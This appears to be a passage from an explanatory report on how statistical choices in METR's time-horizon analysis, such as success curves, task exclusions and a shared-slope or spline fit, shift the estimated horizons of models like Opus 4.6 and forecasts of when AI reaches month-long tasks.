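A forecaster who extends METR's trend also relies on the curve that converts a model's successes and failures into a horizon. In March 2026 METR examined how much the choice of curve mattered for Opus 4.6, whose horizon it put at 12 hours. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks. The standard logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them flatten the curve and raise the 50% horizon. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved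 the model's record.

The table converts the size of each change into a delay in reaching a fixed threshold, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in METR's fitting method | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.2 months |
| Using other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.2 months |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% shorter | 2.7 months |
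| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 25–40% shorter | 1.5 to 2.7 months |
| Counting all longer tasks as eight hours | 10–15% shorter | 0.5 to 0.8 months |

The changes overlap, so one cannot simply add up the delays. The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any effect from zero to 60%. Alternative success curves had the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, raising it by up to 100%, which would make a date based on that stricter standard up to 3.6 months earlier.

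METR also tested the curves by leaving out one group of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that group. The most accurate version assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate for every model. It implies a horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6. A lower estimate for the newest model makes the trend less steep. A line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours reaches a month of work around February 2027, but a line to 8.4 hours reaches it about four months later.

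Nguyen and Fithian used this shared-slope version as the baseline for their October 2026 analysis. They then relaxed another assumption, that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a spline instead, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which could bend anywhere but never fall. The curve was almost flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The flat stretch explains why the step from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the next tenfold step, to five hours.

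The new curves predicted unseen groups of tasks better than the baseline on all 12 measures in the study. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so a date extrapolated from those models hardly changes. But a forecaster in 2023 or 2024 could have mistaken a jump in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes for a large advance when the models had improved only slightly.

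The analysis also estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it into task length. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how fast ability has grown than of which task lengths AI can handle.

This distinction matters most for the month-long threshold. The 228 tasks in the analysis each take people at most 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian found no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line. METR (2026) noted in January that different reasonable ways of extending its set of tasks could produce quite different trends. If ability keeps growing steadily and horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 167 takes about seven months. That increase would take less than four months if difficulty rises only half as fast with task length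 in that range, and about 15 months if difficulty rises twice as fast.
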